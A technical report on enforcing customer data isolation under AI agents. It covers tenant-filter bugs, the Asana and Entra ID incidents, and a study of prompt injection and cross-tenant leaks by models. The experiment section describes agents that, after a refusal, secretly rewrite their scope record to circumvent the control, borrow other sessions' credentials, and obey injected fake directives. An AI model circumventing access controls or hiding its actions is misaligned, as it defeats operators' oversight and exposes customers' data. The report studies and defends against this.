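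The usual response is to start with narrow permissions and widen them when the work requires it. When AgentCap refuses a call, it gives the reason so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that agents consider privilege while planning, so that they choose a route that needs less of it. However, models have been found to turn to more powerful tools after failures, so a refused agent may well ask for too much. Something other than the model therefore has to decide whether to grant more permissions.

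A person can make that decision. AppOmni recommends a supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, so that the user sees each action before it happens. However, ServiceNow has an option, off by default, that turns off supervision for all of an agent's tools if any one of them runs unsupervised.

People tire of approving things. If Dana gave her agent 20 tasks a day like the five-step one and had to approve every step, she would face 100 approval requests a day, 80 of them for reading records or saving internal notes. She would probably soon stop reading them, and her approvals would protect nothing. Yu and colleagues left human approval out of their study, and AgentCap's benchmark results don't measure the burden on approvers either.

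The service can ask far less often if it interrupts only when the agent's authority grows in a way that matters. In Dana's task this happens once, when an agent that has read Alder's records is about to write to someone at Birch. Twenty such tasks would produce 20 questions. With each question, the service could show her the reply and a note that the conversation contains Alder's payment data, so she could check the reply before it was sent. Better still, the service could give Birch's complaint to an agent that had never seen Alder's data, and Dana wouldn't have to answer any questions about it.

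## Permission checks that leave out the customer

Giving each customer a separate agent protects their data only if the programs behind the agent also keep customers apart. A data isolation failure occurs when those programs don't, because a programmer left the customer out of a permission check. This can happen even when the user is genuine and the agent has only the permissions it needs.

### Where the tenant drops out

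In the simplest case, the server checks who the caller is and what they may do, but not which customer owns the requested record. Suppose Lee works only at Birch and asks for ticket 7310, which belongs to another customer, Alder. If Lee has permission to read tickets, the server will return it.

```
ticket = find_ticket(7310)
if caller.can("read tickets"):
    return ticket
```

The server checks that Lee may read tickets but not whose tickets they are, so it returns Alder's. Web developers call this mistake an insecure direct object reference. Adding the condition `ticket.tenant == session.tenant` fixes it. The lookup itself needs this tenant filter, so that Alder's ticket number returns nothing in a session for Birch. Removing the tenant from a tool's arguments isn't enough, because a ticket number also identifies a customer.

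A server can make a similar mistake with tokens, by accepting one without checking which tenant it came from.

```
token = read_token(request)
if signature_is_valid(token):
    return list_users(request.tenant)
```

A valid signature proves that the identity provider issued the token, but not that the token is for the tenant in the request. If the provider signs every customer's tokens with the same key, a token from any customer passes the signature check, so the server also has to check that `token.tenant == request.tenant`.

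Queries that combine tables are easier to get wrong, because a programmer can write a correct filter and still leak data. This query lists Alder's tickets with the name and phone number of the person who filed each one.

```sql
SELECT t.subject, c.name, c.phone
FROM tickets t
LEFT JOIN contacts c ON c.id = t.contact_id
WHERE t.tenant_id = 'alder'
```

The filter covers `tickets` but not `contacts`. If one of Alder's tickets refers to a contact that Birch created, the query returns that contact's details. Adding `AND c.tenant_id = t.tenant_id` to the join line fixes this, and the ticket still appears with the name left blank. Putting the condition in the last line instead would also remove the ticket from the results.

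The server can also check the tenant correctly once and then reuse the result for somebody else.

```
key = "open refund tickets"
if key in cache:
    return cache[key]
cache[key] = query_tickets(session.tenant, "open", "refund")
return cache[key]
```

If two customers, Alder and Birch, share a cache whose key leaves out the tenant, one can receive the other's data. When someone at Alder asks about their tickets first, the next person at Birch who asks the same question gets Alder's tickets. The cache key has to include the tenant, and also the user's permissions if colleagues may see different tickets.

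A query can include the tenant filter and still return other customers' data. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition `tenant_id = 'alder' AND status = 'open' OR priority = 'urgent'` returns every customer's urgent tickets. Code that builds the filter from a user's list of tenants can also drop the condition when the list is empty, so a user with access to no tenants sees every tenant's data. Baig and colleagues test their own service for both faults. The service puts brackets around any condition that a caller supplies, and for an empty list it writes `1 = 0`, which is never true. They note that a single typo could make this condition equivalent to a missing one.

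### Thirty tools and twenty tables

Each of these faults involves only a line or two of code, but a service has many places where a programmer can make one. Baig and colleagues count up to *n* × *m* places to forget a filter when *n* tools read from *m* tables and each tool applies its own filters. With 30 tools and 20 tables, that is 600 places. Thirty tools is realistic. A listing on AWS for the MCP server of Asana, a project-management company, advertises more than 30, and the hotel service that Baig and colleagues run has several dozen.

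The count is an upper limit because few tools read every database table. The table below shows how much this matters if programmers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of forgetting each filter, independently of the others.

| Tables that each of 30 tools reads | Places that need a filter | Chance that at least one lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 9% |
| 10 | 300 | 26% |
| 20 | 600 | 45% |

The count also grows with the service. A new tool adds up to 20 places, and a new tenant column on an old table can add up to 30, in tools that other people wrote earlier.

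A missing filter produces no error because the query is still valid. A developer who tests it on a database with only one customer's data sees the same rows with or without the filter. Ra'fat's test, in which a second tenant asks for the first one's data, would reveal the fault, but only where someone thinks to run it.

Ordinary web applications have the same problem with pages that agent services have with tools. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their count as a security version of a 2010 finding by Bezemer and Zaidman, who studied the cost of maintaining software after programmers adapt it to serve many tenants.

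Agents add to the problem because an MCP server is often a second way to reach data that an application already serves. The application's pages may have had filters for years, but developers have to write every filter again for the new tools unless the tools reuse the same code.

Agents can also run into missing checks that a web page would hide. Dana's page lists only Alder's tickets, so she clicks only on those. A missing check on the page that displays a ticket could go unnoticed for years, until somebody changed the number in the web address. But a model writes the ticket number itself. If it writes 7301 instead of 7310, and 7301 is Birch's, a tool without the check returns Birch's ticket.

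### Asana's MCP server

Asana's customers use its software to plan projects and assign tasks. On 1 May 2025, the company released an MCP server that let AI assistants such as ChatGPT work with the projects and tasks of customers who opted in. Asana's *MCP Server*, a page for developers, called the server experimental and warned that users might run into "bugs, errors, or unexpected results".

The most serious bug, in Asana's MCP server, apparently dated from the server's first release. Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" from one customer's account to other users of the server, according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). Asana found the bug on 4 June, 34 days after the launch, took the server offline and fixed the code. It also told customers that no hack or other malicious activity had caused the problem.

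Customers learned of the bug much later. The notices on Asana's public status page, preserved in IsDown's *MCP Maintenance* (2025), didn't mention a bug for the first eleven days.

| Date in 2025 | What Asana did | What its status page reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Found the bug and shut down the server | No notice yet |
| 5 June | Kept the server offline | Maintenance |
| 16 June | Notified customers | A bug, now fixed, with the server still offline |
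| 17 June | Restored the server | Server operational |

Asana also reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand. That gave administrators a chance to decide whether they still wanted the feature.

Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that about 1,000 customers were affected, a figure repeated in TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That was less than 1% of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. The figure probably counts customers who used the server, since Asana notified all of them, rather than customers whose data somebody else saw. The data at risk could have included project details, discussions and uploaded files, within the limits of what each user had permission to see.

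The bug made cross-tenant access possible, but UpGuard reports no indication that anyone viewed another customer's data, so TechRadar's description of "a month of leaks" goes further than the evidence. Asana had apparently not ruled this out, since it asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and to "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization". It also offered them logs for their own users.

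The recipient of a leak through an agent may not notice it. Someone who sees a stranger's project on the screen will probably wonder why it is there, but an assistant that receives it among twenty others may include one line of it in a summary, and the reader may take that line for their own company's data. SANS's *NewsBites*, a newsletter from a security training organisation, therefore advised customers to check their AI-generated summaries and answers as well as their access logs.

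It is unclear from public accounts which check was missing. The most specific explanation comes from Adversa AI, a security vendor, which says the server reused cached responses without verifying the tenant again. Asana's own statements don't support this. In its customer notice, Asana mentions only a bug in the code. In its report to investors for the quarter that ended on 31 July 2025, it calls the problem a "flaw in the implementation" of its MCP feature and doesn't mention caching. Asana promised customers a fuller report on request.

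An editor at SANS blames incomplete access control, which let users reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but in other customers' accounts. That description fits a server that checked what the user was allowed to do but not which customer owned the record. It fits the caching explanation equally well, because a cached answer would already have passed the same check for someone else, so that explanation remains unconfirmed. All the accounts place the fault in Asana's server, and none mentions prompt injection.

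### Entra ID and a token from another tenant

Entra ID is Microsoft's service for managing a company's user accounts and sign-in rules, and each company's directory in it is a tenant. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw unrelated to AI agents (CVE-2025-55241) that let someone with a token from one tenant act as any user in another, including its most powerful administrators.

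Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, traces a cross-tenant impersonation flaw to two parts of Microsoft's system. The first is the internal "Actor tokens" that Microsoft's own services use when they call one another on a user's behalf. A service that holds one can name the user it is acting for in a separate, unsigned record, which lets it impersonate anyone in its own tenant, as Microsoft intended. The second is Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing directories, which accepted these tokens without checking that the tenant they came from matched the tenant in the request.

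Mollema came across the mismatch while preparing conference talks. The interface should have refused a request with the wrong tenant, but it returned an error saying it could not find the user, which meant it had already accepted the token. Mollema confirmed the cross-tenant access using only test tenants. The flaw probably affected every tenant except those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which Mollema could not test.

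The design of the internal tokens made the missing check much worse. Each token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. The tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules a company uses to restrict its own sign-ins, so customers could not have protected themselves with stricter settings. Reading data through the old interface left no entry in the victim's logs. Changes usually left one, but it would have named a real administrator.

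Guest accounts would have helped an attacker spread between tenants. Companies often give these accounts to outside consultants, and a guest's record contains an identifier that also works in the consultant's home tenant. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have followed these links and, within minutes, gathered enough information to compromise most tenants in the world.

Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft on 14 July. Microsoft opened a case that day and the next day asked for testing to stop. It released a fix worldwide on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that the problem was resolved. On 6 August it also stopped applications from using their own credentials to obtain these tokens for the old interface. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the public register entry published on 4 September, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and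 classifies it as improper authentication.

Customers did not have to do anything, according to the Microsoft advisory quoted in SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise*. Neither Microsoft nor Mollema found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft based its conclusion on internal monitoring data, and customers can't verify that conclusion because they have no logs of what anyone read. The only cross-tenant access on record is Mollema's, between test tenants.

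BodySnatcher, the ServiceNow flaw, came from a secret that was the same for every customer and so could not identify any of them. Entra's tokens did identify their tenant, but the old interface did not check it. The helpdesk's delegation token could fail in the same way. Its `tenant` field protects Birch only if every service that accepts the token, including old and neglected ones, compares that field with the tenant that owns the data before returning it.

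### How often one customer's rows point to another's

A query that joins tables without a second filter leaks data only if some rows refer to another tenant's records. Baig and colleagues audited their hotel service's database for such references. They examined the relationships between tables, such as the one that links a booking to a guest, and found that about two fifths crossed from one tenant to another at least once.

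In the worst relationship, 15.72% of rows referred to another tenant's record, because the hotels share a guest registry. When a guest of one hotel books a room at another, the new booking can refer to the record that the first hotel created. Every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a telephone number. If the helpdesk had the same rate, then for about 157 of every 1,000 Alder tickets, an unfiltered join would return contact details that other customers had entered.

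Another relationship from the same table crossed tenants in only 0.0014% of rows, or 14 in a million. A tester who looked at 1,000 random rows would have about a 1.4% chance of seeing a cross-tenant row. Baig and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge the risk of a join from the tables' names or traffic, so the filter has to cover every table in a query that holds tenant data.

An earlier version of the service would also have hidden such a leak from investigators. Programmers wrote joins as free text, and the audit log recorded only each query's main table. A query that read guests' details through a join would have appeared in the log as a query about bookings.

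The audit measured potential exposure and did not uncover a breach. Baig and colleagues calculated the rates from totals and never ran an unfiltered join on the live system or extracted a guest's record. Their percentages also come from one company, and hotels probably share guests more than payroll customers, for instance, share employees. They withhold the number of relationships for commercial reasons, so two fifths could mean 8 out of 20 or 200 out of 500. A relationship with one stray row also counts as much as the worst one. They expect the mechanism to appear in other systems, but not the same figures.

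Fixing the join can also hide data that customers rely on. If the service hides every guest record that another hotel created, a receptionist may see a booking with no name on it. The operator then has to decide whether the hotels are entitled to share guests' details. If they aren't, the operator has to give each hotel its own copy of the record.

A tenant filter also depends on accurate data in the tenant column. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded. The filter hid these rows from everyone, which protected customers but could make totals badly incomplete. An agent reporting such a total would have no sign that anything was missing. A developer who noticed the gap might change the filter to let these rows through, which would show them to every customer.

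### How old the mistakes are

These cases support Ra'fat's view that agents expose ordinary programming mistakes. The Entra flaw involved no model, and nothing in the public accounts of the Asana flaw suggests that a model misbehaved. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented either flaw. Short-lived credentials would not have helped much either, because Asana's users had valid credentials and the Entra flaw made a token from one tenant work in others.

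The cases give less reason to rely on ordinary discipline as a remedy. Microsoft runs one of the world's most widely used identity services and released a fix three days after learning of the problem, but it had left a tenant comparison out of an interface that could change any customer's directory. Programmers who know exactly what a missing check looks like can still overlook one place among 600. Baig and colleagues call the forgotten filter the failure that "actually occurs in practice", which gives them another reason to apply the filter in one place below the agent.

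It is harder to say whether agents make these mistakes more common. In 2025, an editor at SANS predicted many more bugs like Asana's. The prediction is plausible, since companies are building new ways to access existing data and, as Asana did, opening them to customers while still calling them experimental. But one incident and one database audit can't establish a rate, and a company that finds such a bug before anyone else does may never disclose it.

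Ordinary permission checks also can't cover every case. A correct tenant comparison will always keep Lee out of Alder's tickets. But when Dana is working for Alder, checking her entitlement won't keep her agent out of Birch's tickets, because she is entitled to see those too.

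## Can the model be trusted to choose the customer?

Dana is allowed to read both Alder's and Birch's tickets. If her agent's tools accept a tenant argument, only the model's choice of that argument keeps Birch's tickets out of her work for Alder. Baig and colleagues measured how reliably models make that choice in an experiment published in September 2026, with 373 trials on data from the hotel service they study.

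### A hotel task and three versions of one tool

In each trial, an agent received a hotel operations task and a tool for looking up reservations. Only the tool server held database credentials. The user had access to three hotels but was working in one, much like Dana with an extra client. Baig and colleagues counted a leak whenever the tool returned a row from any hotel except the working one. Every leak was therefore cross-tenant access, but only to data the user was entitled to see, and in a test that the operator ran on itself. They identified leaks from the server's log, not the agent's own account, and recorded separately whether the agent had tried to read another hotel's data.

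| Version | Call that the model writes | What keeps the agent to the working hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument | `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` | The model's choice; the server checks only that the user may reach that hotel |
| No hotel argument | `get_reservations(limit)` | The server, which reads the hotel from a session record |
| Hotel argument and written prohibition | `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` | The model's choice, under a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asks |

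The version with only a hotel argument is a fair example because it includes the check a competent team would write, and that check works.

The agents received four kinds of request. A harmless task served as the control. In the ordinary-looking request, the user claimed to be comparing properties and asked for the same figures from another hotel. An authority injection imitated a privileged system directive. An indirect injection was hidden in a guest's note inside a reservation that the tool returned, like the shopper's line in Alder's complaint.

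Baig and colleagues ran eight model configurations from five providers: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three tiers of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and the small open models Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Some agents reached the server through MCP and others through a command line. The server made the same decision over both routes in all 27 cases the team compared.

### Polite requests leaked more than injections

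When the tool had a hotel argument and no prohibition, 26 of 41 ordinary-looking requests leaked the other hotel's data. The server returned that data every time an agent tried to read it. Leaks varied sharply by model.

| Model, with a hotel argument | Ordinary-looking requests that leaked | Authority injections that leaked | Indirect injections that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
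| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

The overall leak rate for ordinary-looking requests was 63%, but no single model leaked at that rate. Five configurations leaked every time and three never did, so an operator's risk would depend almost entirely on which one it installed.

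Claude's row shows that a model can resist injection and still leak one customer's data to another. Claude refused all 26 blatant injections, and its agents quoted the planted note to the user and suggested finding out how it had got into the record. But it leaked data on every ordinary-looking request, because nothing in those requests resembled an attack. Several agents in the experiment questioned whether the access was authorized and handed over the data anyway. One said that a successful tool call did not prove that the read was authorized and asked the user to confirm, but included the other hotel's figures in the same answer.

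It is debatable whether these were leaks. A user who was entitled to the data asked for it and got it, and a hotel manager might reasonably complain that GPT-5.6 refused. Baig and colleagues deliberately left it unclear in the request whether the user may combine two hotels' figures, so the 26 leaks don't count as 26 errors of judgement.

The two kinds of blatant injection together caused leaks in 46 of 132 trials (35%, 95% confidence interval 27% to 43%). Claude and the GPT-5.6 tiers never leaked, while Gemini leaked in 27 of 36 trials. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every fake directive but ignored every planted guest note, so a defence that works against one kind of injection may do nothing against the other. Some agents that complied cited the injected text as their permission, and one labelled the figures "(Per Corporate audit mode requirements)". Llama never leaked either, but this is weaker evidence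 of resistance than Claude's record, because Llama made no tool call at all in one trial and a model that small may have failed to follow the injected instruction without recognising it as hostile.

### What a written prohibition achieved

With the prohibition in place, none of 33 ordinary-looking requests leaked. The upper end of the 95% interval is 10%.

However, this version was tested only on Claude and the GPT-5.6 tiers, not on Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini, which had obeyed the most injections. GPT-5.6 had already refused every such request without the prohibition, so its 15 trials could not show an improvement. The evidence that the prohibition works comes from Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. That is a large effect, but on only one model, and the upper bound on Claude's leak rate with the prohibition is still about 18%.

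Baig and colleagues describe this version inconsistently. They define it as identical to the first apart from the added instruction, but at one point they write that its interface refuses reads outside the working hotel. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because no agent given the prohibition tried to read another hotel's data.

They less convincingly take another zero as evidence that the interface holds. Blatant injections leaked data in none of 108 trials that had either the prohibition or no hotel argument. But those trials, too, used only Claude and GPT-5.6, and both had refused every blatant injection even when the tool would have served the data, so the zero could be due to the models as easily as the design.

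Other evidence suggests that the value of a written rule varies by model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of data exfiltration by agents doing simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The agents were tested with and without a written policy on when they must ask the user first. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. The newer Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

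### Agents that altered their own scope

The tool without a hotel argument received 56 ordinary-looking requests. The server never accepted a call for another hotel, but data still leaked in 12 of the 56 trials.

The weakness was in the scope record, the session record from which the server read the working hotel. The test had left it unsigned, in a place where agents with general access to the computer could write. After a refusal, 11 of the 13 Gemini agents and one of the 13 GPT-5.4 mini agents made the record name the other hotel and then called the tool normally. None of them told the user. No agent running Claude, GPT-5.6 or the two small models altered the record. Several Claude agents considered it but decided against it, one because that would be "circumventing the control rather than working within it".

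At least 24 of the 56 agents tried to get the other hotel's data: all 13 Gemini agents, eight GPT-5.4 mini agents and three Claude agents. The number may be higher because MCP calls have no field for specifying a hotel, so the log can't show failed attempts made that way.

Baig and colleagues first suspected that general access to the computer determined whether a model altered its scope, because the two small models lacked that access and altered nothing. They ran Claude 15 times with the access and 15 without, keeping everything else the same, and found no leaks in either group. An agent needs the access to alter its scope but won't necessarily use it that way.

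GPT-5.6's good behaviour here may not carry over to other settings either. In another test, OpenAI placed agents in workplace tasks just after they had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the models ran at maximum reasoning effort, while the hotel agents ran at medium. Even so, the contrast is large enough that an operator can't conclude from 15 well-behaved hotel trials that the same model will accept a refusal elsewhere.

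Removing the tenant argument therefore protects customers only if the agent can't change the record that replaces it, so the record needs a signature that the agent can't produce. In the live hotel service, a signed token carries the scope, and the service refused every token with altered contents that Baig and colleagues sent. They didn't create a valid token for comparison, so this part of the evidence covers only refusals.

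The signature also has to cover the working hotel. The live service's token lists every hotel the user may access, so it would not stop an agent from switching among the three. The `tenant` field in Dana's delegation token prevents this switching.

### Log entries that name the wrong user

A signature doesn't prevent an agent from using someone else's valid record. The test stored the records for all its sessions together, and some agents used one from a neighbouring trial. The server labelled each log entry with the trial named in the record, so it attributed those calls to the wrong trial. As a result, one Claude trial appeared to have obeyed a planted instruction when a different agent had made the call. Baig and colleagues caught the error from the entries' timestamps, since each trial lasted only minutes, and did not count the borrowed sessions among the 12.

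They believe that most production logs have the same property. If an agent working for Lee at Birch obtained Dana's token, the helpdesk's log would list Dana as the reader of Alder's tickets. An investigator might suspend her account and leave Lee's agent running. The `act` field, which names the agent in a delegation token, would not help, because the field is part of the token that Lee's agent took. The server would have to record which program made the connection, using evidence from outside the token. Keeping scope records and tokens out of the agent's reach would prevent it from borrowing another user's access.

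Altered records are also easy to miss. The team's first detector looked for sessions that used an unfamiliar record and found five of the 12 cases. In the other seven, the agent had changed the record it already held. The detector found all 12 once it checked the scope in force at every call.

### One company's hotels

The experiment covers only one system, and three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that operates it. They disclose this and report several results that count against their own design or their earlier explanations, but nobody outside the company has repeated the trials.

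Many of the groups are very small. In the version with only a hotel argument, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini each received three ordinary-looking requests, and the small open models received one each. The three GPT-5.6 tiers belong to one generation from one provider, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models. The harmless control had only three trials, all on Claude. In one, the agent tried unprompted to read data beyond its hotel and got nothing, but three trials can't establish how often agents do this.

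The test set-up was also weaker than the live service because it left the scope record unsigned. The 12 leaks are evidence about what agents do with a writable record, but they don't show that the live service would have leaked.

The finding that the server fulfilled all 26 attempts hardly depends on the sample, because a server written to return any hotel on the user's list will do so every time. How often models make such attempts does vary, and the newest models make them much less often.

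### How well the newest models resist

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported OpenAI's own results for the three tiers used in the hotel experiment. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. At these rates, all 15 indirect injections in the version with only a hotel argument would fail about 60% of the time, so the lack of successful injections there doesn't prove that the tiers are immune.

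A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol, so the rate of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems, also found an improvement. It tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra with its safeguards on and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

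Anthropic's models have even lower attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, after 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. These figures come from a different selection of attacks, so they don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

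Much of OpenAI's progress comes from automated practice against attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained to find weaknesses so that developers could fix them before release. It also reports that the latest models score so high on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer separate one model from another. Models fail more often on harder tests. PromptArmor built one from long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on those it had found in real products.

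| Model in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

Results vary widely between models, and a newer version isn't always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell for 50.0% of attacks, compared with 31.4% for the earlier Kimi K3. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 attack scenarios, and every model failed in more than half of them. Cohen and Segal write for Alice, a security vendor, and PromptArmor also sells security services, so both firms benefit when models look vulnerable. Laboratories have the opposite incentive for their own models, which makes public competitions a useful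 check on both groups. NIST, the US standards institute, considers these competitions a unique way to assess systems under adversarial pressure, and its AI centre published the results of one with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan and several laboratories.

This makes it hard to give a model a single failure rate. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with its safeguards on in Anthropic's browser scenarios, but 10.0% succeeded against the model in PromptArmor's office tasks. In the hotel experiment, it refused every blatant injection but granted every polite request. An operator can't tell in advance which of these situations will arise with its customers' data.

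### One million requests

The improvement from Sol to Astra is worth having, but the number of requests matters as much as the rate. Suppose the helpdesk's tools accept a tenant argument and its agents handle one million requests. In 1,000 of them, something in the context pushes the agent towards another customer's tickets that its user may also read. The expected number of leaks is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × failure rate

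The table applies this to the published figures. OpenAI's rates cover many kinds of successful injection, so using them for reads of the wrong customer's data is only an illustration.

| What keeps the agent to the working tenant | Failure rate | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance | 3.77% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra's resistance | 0.21% | 2 |
| Written prohibition, from the hotel trials | 0% observed, upper bound 10% | 0 to about 100 |
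| No tenant argument, and a signed working tenant | None to measure | 0 through the tool |

With Astra, the chance of at least one leak is about 88% if the 1,000 cases are independent. If all one million requests were hostile, the expected number of leaks would be 2,100. Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, because someone who finds wording that works can send it to many customers' agents before anyone notices. Many leaks may therefore occur in the same week, even if the average rate is low.

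More testing gives a more precise estimate of how often attacks succeed, but it can't guarantee that none will. Even if later attackers are no more skilled, the 6,000 failed attacks that Willison wrote about are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.05%, or 500 successes in a million attacks. The operator would also have to retest after every model update, since the hotel results changed completely between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6.

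Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table has no rate to estimate, because the tool has no tenant argument. Even an attacker who controls every word the model writes cannot produce a valid call for Birch's tickets.

With deterministic code, the leak rate is zero only if the server takes the tenant from a signed record, every query carries the tenant filter, and the agent has no other route to the database. Programmers make mistakes in all of these, but deterministic code repeats a mistake whenever the same conditions arise, so a test can find it and one correction removes it. If a model leaks twice in a thousand hostile requests, its operator has no comparable mistake to correct.

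A manager who needs to compare two customers can still do so. The manager selects both in a menu, fixed code checks that the comparison is permitted, and the service signs a session context that covers only those two. The agent can then read both customers' tickets, but nothing a shopper writes in a complaint can add a third customer to the session.

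## Enforcing the customer boundary below the agent, and what it costs

Removing the tenant argument from a tool is one of five rules that Baig and colleagues propose for services like the helpdesk. They tested the rules on their hotel system but acknowledge that they have not formally proved the code follows them everywhere.

### One request through five rules

Suppose Dana, who is working for Alder, asks her agent for the open refund tickets and the name of the shopper who filed each one. Her signed token names Alder as the only tenant for this session. One of the tickets contains the planted line about Birch.

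1. **No tool has a tenant argument.** The model writes `list_tickets(status="open", text="refund")`. If the planted line then steers it towards Birch, the model has no argument in which to name Birch. This prevents both injected and mistaken choices of tenant.
2. **The scope comes only from a signed token.** A proxy in front of the server deletes any header in which the caller claims an identity. The server verifies the token's signature and reads "alder" from it. Someone who bypasses the agent and sends requests directly therefore can't pose as another user or add a tenant to a token.
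3. **A layer below the tool applies the tenant filter.** The programmer who wrote `list_tickets` asked only for open tickets that mention refunds, and the lower layer adds the condition for Alder. A forgotten filter in one tool can no longer leak data.
4. **Every joined table gets the filter too.** The shoppers' names come from the `contacts` table. The tool's author declares this join instead of writing it as SQL text, so the lower layer can add the tenant condition and record both tables in the audit log. A ticket that refers to one of Birch's contacts comes back without a name. This closes the leak that the audit of the hotel database found between joined tables.
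5. **One output function removes personal data that the task doesn't need.** All results pass through it on their way to the model. If `list_tickets` also fetched phone numbers, the function masks them, so an injection that succeeds later has less to send out.

The second rule must be used with the first, because some agents in the hotel trials got around a tool that had no hotel argument by rewriting an unsigned scope record.

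The fifth rule limits the damage within one tenant but does not keep tenants apart. The hotel service masks contact details and reduces dates of birth to a year, but it leaves guests' names visible because a front desk has to know who is arriving. No setting turns the masking off. In a random sample of 500 records, every phone number was masked. However, the masking function identifies personal data by column name. It would needlessly mask a company's switchboard number in a column called `phone`, and it would miss a number that a shopper typed into the text of a complaint. A helpdesk keeps much of its personal data in such text, so the rule would protect a helpdesk less well than it protects a booking system.

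### The database or one guarded module

Baig and colleagues describe two places to apply the tenant filter. The database engine can apply it, through row-level security or a substitute, so that the application's account can't read the tables unfiltered. Alternatively, the account can read everything, and a single module in the application adds the filter to every query.

The hotel service builds its database queries in a module that is hard to bypass by accident. The code that sends queries to the database rejects plain SQL text and accepts only query objects from the module, which won't build one without an entitlement. An automated analysis of the source code found that every tool that reads customers' data goes through the module.

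| | Filter in the database engine | Filter in one application module |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the database | A policy or view for each table | None |
| A programmer forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The module adds it, and plain SQL causes an error |
| Code opens its own connection with the application's account | An error or no rows, until the code sets a tenant | **Every tenant's rows** |

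Suppose a programmer at the helpdesk writes a nightly reporting script that connects directly to the database. If the filter is in the module, the script can read every customer's tickets and nothing alerts the programmer, whereas a filter in the database would make the script fail on its first run.

A module also needs upkeep. The one in the hotel service relies on a handwritten list that records each table's tenant column and whether the table marks deleted rows. Three entries were wrong, and one of them caused the service to return records that customers had deleted. Baig and colleagues now compare the list with the live database every time they run their tests.

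They consider the database engine the safer place to enforce the customer boundary, but they run the module in production because changing the production database requires formal approval. They have tried the engine version only on a local copy. The service will not start until the operator chooses one of the two, so nobody gets the weaker protection by default.

### Row-level security in three databases

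In PostgreSQL, the helpdesk could protect its tickets with a policy like this.

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE tickets FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_tenant ON tickets
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

The second line applies the policy to the table's owner as well. The policy compares each row with `app.tenant`, a setting the server fills in from Dana's token. According to the PostgreSQL manual, a policy of this form also applies to writes, so an agent working for Alder can't create a ticket under Birch's name.

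A later policy can undo this protection. PostgreSQL joins ordinary policies with OR, so if someone adds a policy that shows urgent tickets to support staff, those staff see every customer's urgent tickets. Declaring the tenant policy "restrictive" joins it to the others with AND, but the table then needs at least one ordinary policy before anyone can see any rows.

Some checks, including uniqueness checks, also bypass row security. If ticket numbers had to be unique across all customers, an agent at Alder that got an error when it tried to create ticket 7301 would learn that another customer was already using that number. Numbering tickets separately for each customer avoids this.

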